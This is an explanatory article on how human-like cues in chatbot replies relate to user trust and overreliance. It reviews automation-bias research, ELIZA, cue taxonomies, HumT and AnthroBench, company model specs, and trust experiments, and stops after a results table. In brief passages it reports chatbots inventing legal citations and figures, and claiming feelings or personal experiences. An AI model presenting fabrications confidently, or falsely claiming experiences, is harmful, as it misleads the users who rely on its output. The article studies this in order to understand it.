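# Anthropomorphic cues in chatbots and user overreliance on AI-generated work

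## Trust, reliance and human-like machines: the basic ideas

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as feelings, intentions or understanding, to something that is not human. Chatbots can prompt this by conversing in ordinary language, using the word "I" and often beginning a reply with encouragement or sympathy. Researchers call these features anthropomorphic cues. Overreliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since they came into everyday use, psychologists and computer scientists have studied whether human-like cues lead to overreliance, and how much work the resulting mistakes cause.

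Suppose an employee of a housing association asks a chatbot to turn a tenant survey into a one-page summary for the board. The chatbot replies, "Happy to help! I know these reports can be a slog", and then writes four polished paragraphs. In the summary, the share of tenants with damp in their homes is 43 per cent, but the survey figure is 34 per cent. The employee reads the summary once, likes it and sends it on without checking it against the survey.

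It is hard to tell from outside why this happened. The friendly opening may have made the employee trust the page, or the employee may have been late for a meeting and ready to send on anything that looked complete. Lawyers have made the same kind of mistake with more at stake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up.

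### Why a well-formed sentence can be false

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of text. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that the model learns during this training to predict each token from its relation to the ones before it. Developers then train the model further to answer questions helpfully.

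Nearly every sentence in the training text carries information about grammar and tone, so models become very good at both. But this fluency doesn't ensure that a model gets a specific fact right, such as the share of tenants who reported damp in one association's survey. "34 per cent of tenants reported damp" and "43 per cent of tenants reported damp" are equally good English, and only someone with the survey can tell which is correct. A model that has the survey in its input will usually reproduce the right number, and many chatbots now search or calculate before they answer. When they do make a mistake, the sentence around it reads just as smoothly.

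A person's careful prose is at least weak evidence of careful work, because someone who took trouble over the wording often took trouble over the numbers too. This inference fails for chatbots because they can produce good prose with no extra effort. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who mistake stylistic polish for reliability, and note that models produce fabricated content in the same confident language as facts.

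### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard vocabulary for trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory control. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed that research and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, and they measure reliance by recording what people do.

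In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to use the machine, which may or may not lead to action. Workload, lack of time and people's confidence in their own skill also affect what they do. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to take manual control, while those with low self-confidence and high trust tend to leave the machine in charge. So the employee could distrust the chatbot and still send its page two minutes before a nine o'clock meeting. A colleague could give the chatbot top marks for trust on a questionnaire and still check every number because the board insists on it. Higher trust scores therefore do not show that people rely on a machine more, let alone that they rely on it too much.

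Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, meaning how well it matches the system's actual ability, so more trust is not bad in itself. Overtrust is trust that exceeds this ability. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's ability, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust".

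Their concept of functional specificity also fits chatbots well. Trust has high functional specificity when a person trusts each part of a system according to that part's ability, and low specificity when one overall impression determines their trust in the whole system. A chatbot may be excellent at phrasing but less dependable with numbers. An employee with one general level of trust in it will trust its numbers more because its phrasing is good.

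### Counting overreliance

To count overreliance, a researcher needs to know whether each output was right and what the user did with it. That gives four outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts:

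P(accept | AI wrong) = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

The underreliance rate is the share of right outputs that the user rejects, P(reject | AI right). Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two users each accept 80 answers.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Total accepted | 80 | 80 |
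| Overreliance | 4 ÷ 20 = 20% | 16 ÷ 20 = 80% |
| Underreliance | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 16 ÷ 80 = 20% |

Ada mostly tells good answers from bad. Ben accepts 80 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers, so whether an answer is correct doesn't affect whether he accepts it. A company that logged only how often people accept the chatbot's answers would see no difference between the two.

The overreliance rate can also mislead when it stands alone. Someone who rejects all 100 answers scores zero, and gets nothing out of the chatbot. If a warning label lowers overreliance, it may have made people more discerning or merely more reluctant, and only the underreliance rate will show which. (Signal detection measures, which psychologists use for error finding, separate the two.)

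The share of wrong answers that a person accepts is also easily confused with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. For Ben, the first is 80 per cent and the second is 16 out of 80, or 20 per cent. Suppose a better model gets only 2 answers in 100 wrong. If Ben's habits stayed the same, he would pass on one or two errors instead of 16, but he would still be overrelying at the same rate. His habits might even get worse. Lee and See describe experiments in which people who had several tasks and a highly reliable machine became poor at noticing its failures, whereas people whose only task was to watch the machine caught almost all of them.

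Overreliance is harder to count in drafts, because a page may contain forty statements of which one is wrong. Accepting the error then means leaving that statement in. Liu and colleagues put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's replies and measured how much of it ended up in the final submissions of 77 participants.

Definitions also differ in strictness. Some researchers speak of overreliance only when the person would have made a better choice alone. The employee overrelied by that test, because the survey was available. A user who asks about an unfamiliar subject and can't check the answer may have relied on it reasonably, even if it was wrong, but the simple formula treats both cases the same. Ibrahim and colleagues use a broader definition that includes handing a machine decisions that a person ought to make. Most experiments measure only whether people accept wrong output, because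 researchers can count that.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, one possible cause of overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated system's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly prompted pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of these pilots did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation bias*, later defined the term by errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because no prompt came.

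Linda Skitka, a psychologist who worked with Mosier, measured both errors in students. In the first experiment of Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator and responded to 100 events. Half of the students had an automated aid, and they knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and the aided students missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average, an overreliance rate of about 65 per cent. Even so, the aided group responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68.

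The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong instructions.

To find the reason, Skitka ran three further studies in which students read scenarios that showed the computer's message beside the gauge readings and gave the reliability of each. The preference for the computer disappeared, although in two of the scenarios students tended to favor whichever source told them to act. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mostly because they never look at the other evidence, and less because they look and dismiss it. Chatbot users seldom see the survey beside the draft, or a figure for the draft's reliability.

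Other researchers put more weight on excessive trust. Jovchevski and colleagues accommodate both explanations by distinguishing a weak form of the bias, in which the person does not consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. The employee with the closed survey is an example of the weak form. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training does not prevent it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm err abandon it even though it outperforms them.

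### Why people respond to programs as if to people

None of those aids had a personality. The study of machines that seem to have one goes back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IEEE Spectrum's *Why people demanded privacy to confide in the world's first chatbot* gives his program that title. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, cut the sentence up around them and put the parts into a stock phrase. In "It seems that you hate me", it matched only "you" and "me" and did not use the meaning of "hate". It dropped everything before "you", kept "hate", swapped the pronouns and returned "What makes you think I hate you".

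Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum argued that users likewise credited ELIZA with knowledge and insight, and that these were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". He supported this interpretation with a sample dialogue but no experiment. ELIZA also supplied almost no facts, so users had little to accept wrongly. A modern chatbot can prompt the same assumptions while also supplying figures that users may wrongly accept.

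Clifford Nass and colleagues studied the subject in laboratory experiments. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed these experiments in *Machines and Mindlessness* and claimed that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers, including politeness, reciprocity and gender stereotypes. This view is known as "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon explicitly rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation, arguing that people respond automatically and need not believe a computer has feelings to treat it politely. If so, a user could sincerely deny that a chatbot is anything like a person and still react to its friendliness.

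The best-known of these experiments, published in 1994, was not replicated in a larger study. In the original, a desktop computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, as if out of politeness, but there were only ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average rating of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but also notes that participants today may assume the two computers share data.

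It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. The desktop computer in both experiments called itself "this computer", never "I", and showed no emotion. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the social response should still apply to chatbots, which are newer and give stronger social cues. This is an expectation, and the 1994 result can no longer substitute for testing it.

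In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three causes to explain why people see a mind in a machine on some occasions and not on others. People anthropomorphize more when their knowledge of human beings comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing in front of them, and when they lack social connection. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* gives eyes or a voice as examples of features that bring human knowledge to mind. Applied to chatbots, the theory predicts that the same reply will seem more human to users who are lonely or puzzled by the system's behaviour than to others. The theory does not cover whether those users will then believe a percentage in a chatbot's draft.

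### From cue to repair

Lee and See linked the two lines of research. They warned that when a machine acts as a conversational partner, people may attribute human characteristics to it and so form false expectations and misplaced trust. They were writing about synthetic speech, years before chatbots could draft a board paper, and presented this as a risk for designers to evaluate.

Applied to the housing association, their warning becomes a sequence that experiments can test one step at a time. The cues, a cheerful opening and the use of "I", may raise the employee's trust. That trust, together with the tidy prose, may lead the employee to expect the figures to be as sound as the sentences. The employee then accepts the page without noticing the wrong figure. Any of these steps can fail. A user may like the tone and still check the numbers. People can also over-rely on a machine without these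 cues, as Skitka's students did when they followed wrong instructions from an aid that had no charm and that they underrated.

The last step is to repair the mistake, and how much work that takes depends on who finds it and when. The employee could have corrected 43 to 34 in a minute with the survey open. A board member who has already quoted the figure in a grant application has to trace it to its source, write to the funder and check the other numbers on the page.

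## The human-like cues in chatbot replies and why they are there

The chatbot that summarised the tenant survey opened with "Happy to help! I know these reports can be a slog". The word "I" suggests a speaker, "happy" suggests a feeling, and the remark about the slog expresses sympathy and implies experience of writing such reports. Researchers who want to know whether this kind of wording affects readers have to study each cue separately, because the cues may not all have an effect.

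### Groups of cues

*A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 types of such wording. The team took 395 exchanges, each a user's message and the system's reply, from 50 news articles, research papers and social media posts. In each case, someone had described the system as human-like or the exchange as harmful. At least two researchers annotated every reply, and the team kept adding sources until they found no new types.

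Their list covers only text. In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) propose a scheme that also covers the interface, with four dimensions: perceptual cues such as a face or a name, linguistic cues such as pronouns and tone, behavioural cues such as adapting to the user, and cognitive cues, which suggest reasoning or reflection. Each dimension runs from weak to strong. For example, a realistic face is a stronger perceptual cue than two dots for eyes.

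The table places six everyday groups of cues in both schemes. The examples are real replies, except for the last.

| Group | Example | Closest type in DeVrio and colleagues | Closest dimension in Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reference | "Hello, this is Bing." (Microsoft's Bing Chat) | Self-awareness and identity | Linguistic |
| Claims of feeling or experience | "I can feel happy, sad, angry, surprised, curious" (Bing Chat) | Emotions | Linguistic |
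| Sympathy and praise | "That's totally understandable. Life can be a lot sometimes" (Inflection's Pi) | Emotions | Cognitive |
| Small talk and follow-up questions | "So, how are you doing this morning, Dee?" (the companion app Replika) | Relationships | Linguistic |
| Adaptation to the user | "I trust you and I like you too!" (Bing Chat, to a user who had just written the same) | Reciprocation | Behavioural |
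| Interface features: name, voice, typing delay, emoji | "Maya is typing…" | None, except that emoji count as emotions | Perceptual |

These types of cue can overlap. "I think" is both a self-reference and a hedge, meaning a word or phrase that signals uncertainty. DeVrio and colleagues point out that hedges may warn the reader that an answer could be wrong, but may also suggest that the chatbot is a good judge of its own limits. Even a disclaimer that the chatbot isn't human, such as "I'm just a language model!", can act as a cue because it sounds like someone describing themselves.

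The taxonomy shows what kinds of cue exist but not how common they are. Its examples are skewed toward startling replies, because those are the ones people post. Of the 50 sources, 15 concern Bing Chat, whose replies in the collection include pleas not to be hated. An office worker is much more likely to see "Happy to help!" than a plea like that.

### One reply, two versions

A chatbot's reply can report the same information without the human-like cues. Here is a longer version of the chatbot's message about the survey, compared sentence by sentence with a plain version.

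| With cues | Without cues |
|---|---|
| Happy to help! I know these reports can be a slog. | |
| I read through the survey and was sad to see that 43 per cent of tenants have damp in their homes. | In the survey, 43 per cent of tenants have damp in their homes. |
| I think the north block should come first, because most of the complaints are from there. | The north block should probably come first, because most of the complaints are from there. |
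| You've clearly put a lot of care into this! How did the board react last year? | |

The figure for damp is wrong in both versions (the survey's figure was 34 per cent), so the plain version is no more accurate. It is much shorter, though, at 28 words instead of 64. If readers checked it more carefully, that might be because it leaves out the friendliness or because the number is easier to spot.

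In the third row, "probably" replaces "I think" because the plain version would otherwise have sounded more certain. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) illustrates levels of human-likeness with answers to a question about the capital of Malawi. The plain answer is "The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe" and the most human-like is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." These answers differ in confidence as well as friendliness, so researchers who used them in an experiment could not tell which of the two affected people's trust.

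### Measuring human-likeness

Cheng and colleagues also devised a score for the human-like tone of a text, called HumT. They use GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to compute how probable the text is after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

HumT(text) = log [ P("He said" or "She said" + text) ÷ P("It said" + text) ]

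"Hello!" scores above zero because a person is more likely than an object to say it. Computer code scores below zero. A score of 0.08 means that the text is about 1.08 times as probable with a human speaker as with "it". To check the measure, four annotators judged whether 120 texts sounded human-like. They mostly agreed with one another, and the texts they judged human-like had higher scores on average.

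HumT uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so its score for a long report reflects the greeting but not the closing question. It also combines all the cues into one number. Features associated with high scores include pronouns, especially "I", and warm words, while long words and analytical language are associated with low scores. Cheng and colleagues found that more human-like replies also tend to sound socially closer (a correlation of 0.87) and lower in status (−0.80). They measured closeness and status with the same technique as HumT, comparing phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", which may partly explain why the correlations are so strong.

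Another approach is to count separate cues over a whole conversation. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a test called AnthroBench that looks for 14 behaviours in four categories:

- claims to be a person, including any use of "I" or "we"
- claims to have inner states, such as emotions or desires
- claims to have a body
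- relationship-building, which includes empathy and "validation", meaning that the reply affirms the user's opinions or feelings as legitimate.

In AnthroBench, a language model plays the user. It opens each conversation with one of 960 prepared messages and continues until the chatbot has replied five times, which gives 4,800 replies per chatbot. Three other language models label each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counts as present if two of the three find it. Pronoun use is measured by a word count. The labelling models agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

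The researchers tested four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. All four had similar profiles of human-like behaviour. Validation and first-person pronouns each appeared in more than half of every model's replies, and no other behaviour did so for all four. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in the second reply or later, so a test that stops after one reply will miss many of them.

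These frequencies probably overstate what an office worker sees. The researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like behaviour, for instance by asking what the chatbot enjoyed doing as a child. They also chose conversations in which the user wants advice, and left out tasks such as writing a CV. Friendship and life coaching produced the most cues, while career advice and trip planning produced fewer. No scenario resembled a request to summarise a survey. All four models now have successors.

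Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the behaviours they count affect how human a chatbot seems to real people. They had 1,101 participants chat for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. On average, participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Their short written descriptions of the first version also tended slightly more towards wording that fits a person. Because the two versions differed in every category of cue at once, we can't tell from the result how much any one cue, such as saying "I" or expressing sympathy, contributed. The study also measured only how human the chatbot seemed, and gave participants no wrong answers to accept or reject.

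### Where the cues come from

Models learn from text in which people often write about themselves, which probably explains some of the strangest replies in DeVrio and colleagues' collection. Google's Bard told a user that "once I started trying higher-quality incense, I realized how much better it is", and Meta's chatbot offered an "almost-new portable air conditioning unit that I never ended up using". Both read like posts from a hobby forum or a neighbourhood group. The models had learned what people tend to write there, including claims about personal experience that could only be true of a person.

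Cheng and colleagues scored a large sample of web text and found its tone less human-like than that of chatbot replies. They infer that the chatbots' tone comes mainly from the later stages of training, in which developers first train the model on example conversations that show how an assistant should reply. Raters then compare pairs of replies to the same message, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more probable. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because most web pages are not conversations, and conversations sound more human-like than text such as product manuals.

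Raters' preferences do not seem to explain why chatbots sound friendly. Across five collections of comparisons between replies, Cheng and colleagues found that the preferred replies were on average slightly less human-like than the rejected ones, by about 4 per cent in one collection. Greetings were an exception. Training a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on 500 randomly chosen comparisons also made its tone less human-like.

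If the later stages of training do produce the tone, raters' average preferences are unlikely to be the main reason. The example conversations are a more likely cause, since developers who want a helpful assistant tend to include replies that sound like one. Developers may also favour the tone when they choose between models. In the chat portion of RewardBench, a standard test, a reply that begins "Sure, I can help with that!" counts as better than one that answers directly. But in one of its mathematics tests, "I" appears in 94 per cent of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones.

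Training can also push different cues in opposite directions. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that developers train models to be friendly but to avoid mentioning a childhood or a family. This would fit their finding that the models often validated users and rarely claimed to have a body, but they had no access to the training of all four models and offer the explanation as a conjecture. Some researchers have trained models to be warmer, which can affect accuracy as well as tone.

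After training, a company can still change a model's manner with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The experiment with 1,101 people used the same Gemini model with two different system prompts. The prompt that asked for human-like behaviour produced more of it than the model showed with no such prompt, and the other produced less. A housing association that buys a chatbot for its tenants could therefore add or remove a breezy personality in an afternoon.

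The name, the voice and the typing animation are product decisions and need no model training. Xiao and colleagues write that designers add such features to make a product easier to use, win trust, encourage people to take part or simulate companionship. DeVrio and colleagues add commercial reasons, such as getting a customer to complete a purchase. Not every cue has such a purpose. A typing animation may only cover the seconds the software needs to produce an answer.

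The conversation itself also adds human-like cues, because the text that a model continues includes its own earlier replies. A chatty start therefore makes a chatty continuation more likely. Consistent with this, AnthroBench found that a reply with human-like behaviour was more likely to follow another such reply than to follow a neutral one. But some of that pattern may be due to the topic, since a user who talks about burnout in one message will usually still be talking about it in the next.

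### What the companies ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values, and cannot rely on specific instructions alone. The new version therefore has five general values and far fewer detailed rules.

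Most of the detailed guidance on style has gone from OpenAI's Model Spec. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), style should now depend more on each user's preferences. Someone who likes a chatty assistant would then get more human-like cues than someone who asks for bare facts. This would make the cues harder to study, because two people using the same model would read differently worded replies.

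Of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec, human agency is the most relevant to dependence. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another value, care, includes doing work that people can rely on. The two can conflict because employees have less reason to keep practising how to check drafts as the drafts become more dependable.

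Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new text also calls the model "GPT", where earlier versions called it "the assistant". This replaces the name of a role with the name of a product, but users see the change only if they read the document, so it is not itself a cue. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI cautions that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

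Anthropic's document is a constitution for its model Claude. The encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)* describes a section on "Claude's nature" that acknowledges uncertainty about whether Claude might have some form of consciousness or moral status. This affects what a chatbot should tell users about itself. If its developer regards the question as open, both "I have no feelings" and "I was sad to see the damp figures" claim more than the developer does.

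### Should a chatbot say "I"?

Computer scientists were arguing about human-like cues long before language models existed. In 1993, Ben Shneiderman objected to programs that greeted people with sentences like "Hi! I am going to ask you some questions" instead of plain ones like "This is a multiple choice exercise". According to Cheng and colleagues, he thought such language misleads and confuses users and undermines their sense of their own humanity.

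The main argument for having chatbots say "I" is ease of use. Xiao and colleagues argue that people already know how to hold a conversation, so a system that talks in familiar terms takes less effort to use. They think researchers have paid too much attention to the risks of human-like design and too little to its benefits. They would adjust the cues to the setting, with more conversational language in education and less in finance, where a transaction should feel serious. Their paper is a review and a proposal, and they did not test the scheme on users. They also accept that human-like language can raise users' expectations, which makes them angrier when the system fails.

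Another argument for the first person is that it makes clear who did what. An employee who reads "I could not open the second attachment, so the summary covers only the first" knows what happened. Without "I", the sentence becomes "The second attachment could not be opened", which leaves it unclear whether the chatbot failed or the file is damaged. As chatbots take on longer tasks, it becomes more important for users to know which steps the software carried out.

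Critics worry that "I" seems to imply a mind. Cheng and colleagues consider warm and intimate language from a language model insincere because they think the model has no understanding or emotion behind it. Some participants in their study agreed and disliked it when a chatbot apologised or pretended to care. These objections apply to "I'm sorry" and "I care", but much less to "I could not open the attachment", which describes something the software did.

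DeVrio and colleagues note that an apology suggests someone who can take the blame, which raises a separate worry about accountability. When Bing Chat could not answer one question, it replied "Sorry! That's on me", and Meta's chatbot promised to "strive to be more thoughtful and accurate". A colleague who breaks such a promise faces consequences. A chatbot's apology does not change the model's training, although a chatbot with a memory feature may keep a note of the mistake. If the board acts on the wrong damp figure, it will want an explanation from the employee, and the chatbot's apology does not correct the report.

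Banning the pronoun "I" would not remove these problems. "This assistant cares about your tenants" avoids the pronoun but still attributes a feeling to the software. A narrower rule would allow "I" in statements about what the software did, but not in claims to a body, a friendship or an emotion. Amelia Glaese and colleagues proposed similar rules for dialogue systems in 2022. As DeVrio and colleagues summarise them, those rules prohibit claims to a body, relationships, opinions, emotions or being human, but do not forbid the word "I".

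This compromise keeps most of what each side wants, but it assumes that the pronoun does little harm on its own. Ibrahim and colleagues call it "relatively innocuous" compared with claims of inner states. Their experiment cannot confirm this because it varied the pronoun together with everything else. To settle the matter, researchers would have to change only "I" and measure whether people trust the answers more and accept more of the wrong ones.

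## Whether human-like cues raise trust

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn and colleagues (2024) varied whether the chatbot used the word "I" and, separately, whether a synthetic voice read its replies aloud. They measured how far people trusted the answers, but did not give them wrong answers to accept or reject. Two later experiments varied several cues together. The three experiments involved more than 4,500 people in total, and they give less support than one might expect to the idea that people trust a chatbot more because it seems human.

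### A voice and the word "I"

Cohn and colleagues recruited 2,165 adults in the United States and showed them what looked like a chatbot. The replies came from a script, so everyone received the same information. Each person clicked a button to ask 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as "How much is a dash of salt?" Each reply began "Here's what I found" for about half of the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the others. About half of each group also heard a synthetic voice read the reply aloud, while the rest saw only text.

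After each reply, participants rated its accuracy and how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and said whether they would check it against other sources. At the end, they rated the trustworthiness of the whole system on a five-point scale and answered five questions about how human it seemed.

The word "I" did not make the system seem more human or more trustworthy overall. When individual answers used "I", people rated those about medication as slightly more accurate and less risky, but those about careers as slightly less accurate and more risky. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" suggested an expert in the medication answers and a personal opinion in the career answers. They also suspect that many participants stopped reading the opening phrase, which was the same 20 times in a row. The pronoun is more noticeable when a chatbot writes "I was sad to see" in the middle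 of a summary.

The voice had a clearer effect. People who heard it found the system more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate, although the words were identical. The statistical model's coefficients imply that a typical participant had about a 38 per cent chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" with the voice and about 33 per cent without it. But the voice did not change the overall rating of trustworthiness, the perceived risk or people's stated willingness to check the answers elsewhere.

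The paper probably makes the accuracy results look more certain than they are. It reports a standard error (a measure of an estimate's uncertainty) of 0.004 for the voice's effect on accuracy ratings but 0.03 for its effect on risk ratings, even though the same people gave both. If the true figure for accuracy is closer to 0.03, the voice's effect on accuracy ratings is still about three standard errors from zero, which is fairly good evidence. The evidence for the effects of "I" on accuracy ratings would be much weaker.

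Participants who rated the system as more human-like also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. This correlation was strong, but neither cue raised trustworthiness ratings. The correlation may exist because some people give generous ratings to everything. It may also exist because one of the five questions about human-likeness asked how competent the system was, so the score partly measured competence, which is a good reason to trust a system.

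### What people notice

One pronoun may be too small a detail to affect how human a chatbot seems. To find out what makes a chatbot seem human, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants chatted for about four minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told them they were talking to a chatbot and instructed the chatbot not to claim to be human. Afterwards, they asked participants to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not.

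About 32 per cent of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5 per cent how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, and just as few mentioned warmth. These percentages are rough, because a Google model sorted the answers into categories, and when two of the researchers sorted a sample of 100 themselves, they often disagreed. Even many sorting errors would not explain so large a gap between conversation flow and consciousness.

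The same people responded very differently on rating scales, where 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious and 78 per cent as empathetic. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that such questions may prompt people to think of the chatbot in this way. Someone who has just discussed soup recipes with a chatbot may never have wondered whether it was conscious before reading the question.

The qualities that people mentioned most, such as keeping track of a conversation and understanding what the user wants, make a chatbot seem more human but also make it work better. Users may therefore trust a human-like chatbot more because it works well, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of human-likeness without an experiment.

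### A friendlier chatbot and a game for money

For their second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues built four versions of the chatbot and divided 2,400 people in six countries among them. The versions differed in two groups of cues, which the researchers could switch on separately:

- **Design:** a name such as Alex, a human emoji as its picture, informal wording, emojis in the text, and replies that varied in speed and length.
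- **Sociability:** empathy, warmth, friendly follow-up questions and adaptation to the user's style.

The plainest version had a robot emoji and a steady, factual manner. All four used GPT-4o.

The chatbot with both groups of cues scored 0.386 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale than the plain version. Each group of cues alone produced about half of that increase. Ratings of competence and intelligence did not change significantly.

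To measure trust, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the system, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other people. Participants also played a version of the Trust Game, which economists developed in the 1990s to measure trust by what people do with money.

Each participant started with 100 points, which the researchers later converted into a cash bonus. The participant chose a number of points, x, to send to the AI. The researchers tripled this amount, and the AI decided how much of it, y, to give back:

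participant's final points = (100 − x) + y, where y can be anything from 0 to 3x

The number of points a participant sends to the AI is the measure of trust. A participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the AI receives 180. If the AI returns 90, the participant finishes with 130 points and is better off for having trusted it. If it returns nothing, the participant is left with 40.

People sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like version as to the plainest one, with a difference of 0.002 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices are spread, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. Because a study can be too small to detect a real difference, the team also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out any difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Answers to the trust questions also showed no significant overall increase.

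People did not trust the most human-like version with more of their money, but they sent it more messages than the plain one, a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. Some of this difference may be because the human-like version also wrote more, which gave people more to reply to. In the first study, 76 per cent of participants said they would prefer a more human-like chatbot than the one they had just used.

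The Trust Game mostly measures whether a player expects fair treatment, which limits its use as a test of whether people believe a chatbot. The researchers told participants that the AI was trying to maximise its own points, so a sensible person might send it nothing and still fully trust its advice on boiling rice. The employee who receives a summary of a tenant survey needs to know whether 43 per cent is the right figure. The question about correct information is closer to that situation, but it records only what people say about their trust.

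### Competence against warmth

The human-like version in that experiment seemed no more competent than the plain one. This may be why people did not trust it more, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues favour this explanation. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested competence and warmth separately. Its 115 participants, mostly young adults in Los Angeles, had more than 2,000 exchanges with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. Each person talked about one subject: biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships.

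Fifty-eight participants tried nine versions of the chatbot, each of them twice. The researchers created these versions by instructing the model to combine minimal, medium or maximal warmth with minimal, medium or maximal competence. The other 57 participants tried nine versions with different levels of cognitive empathy (showing that one understands another person's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). After every two exchanges, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales, with a single question for trust.

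The table gives the average change in the ratings when a trait went from minimal to maximal.

| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | No clear change | +2.31 |
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear change |

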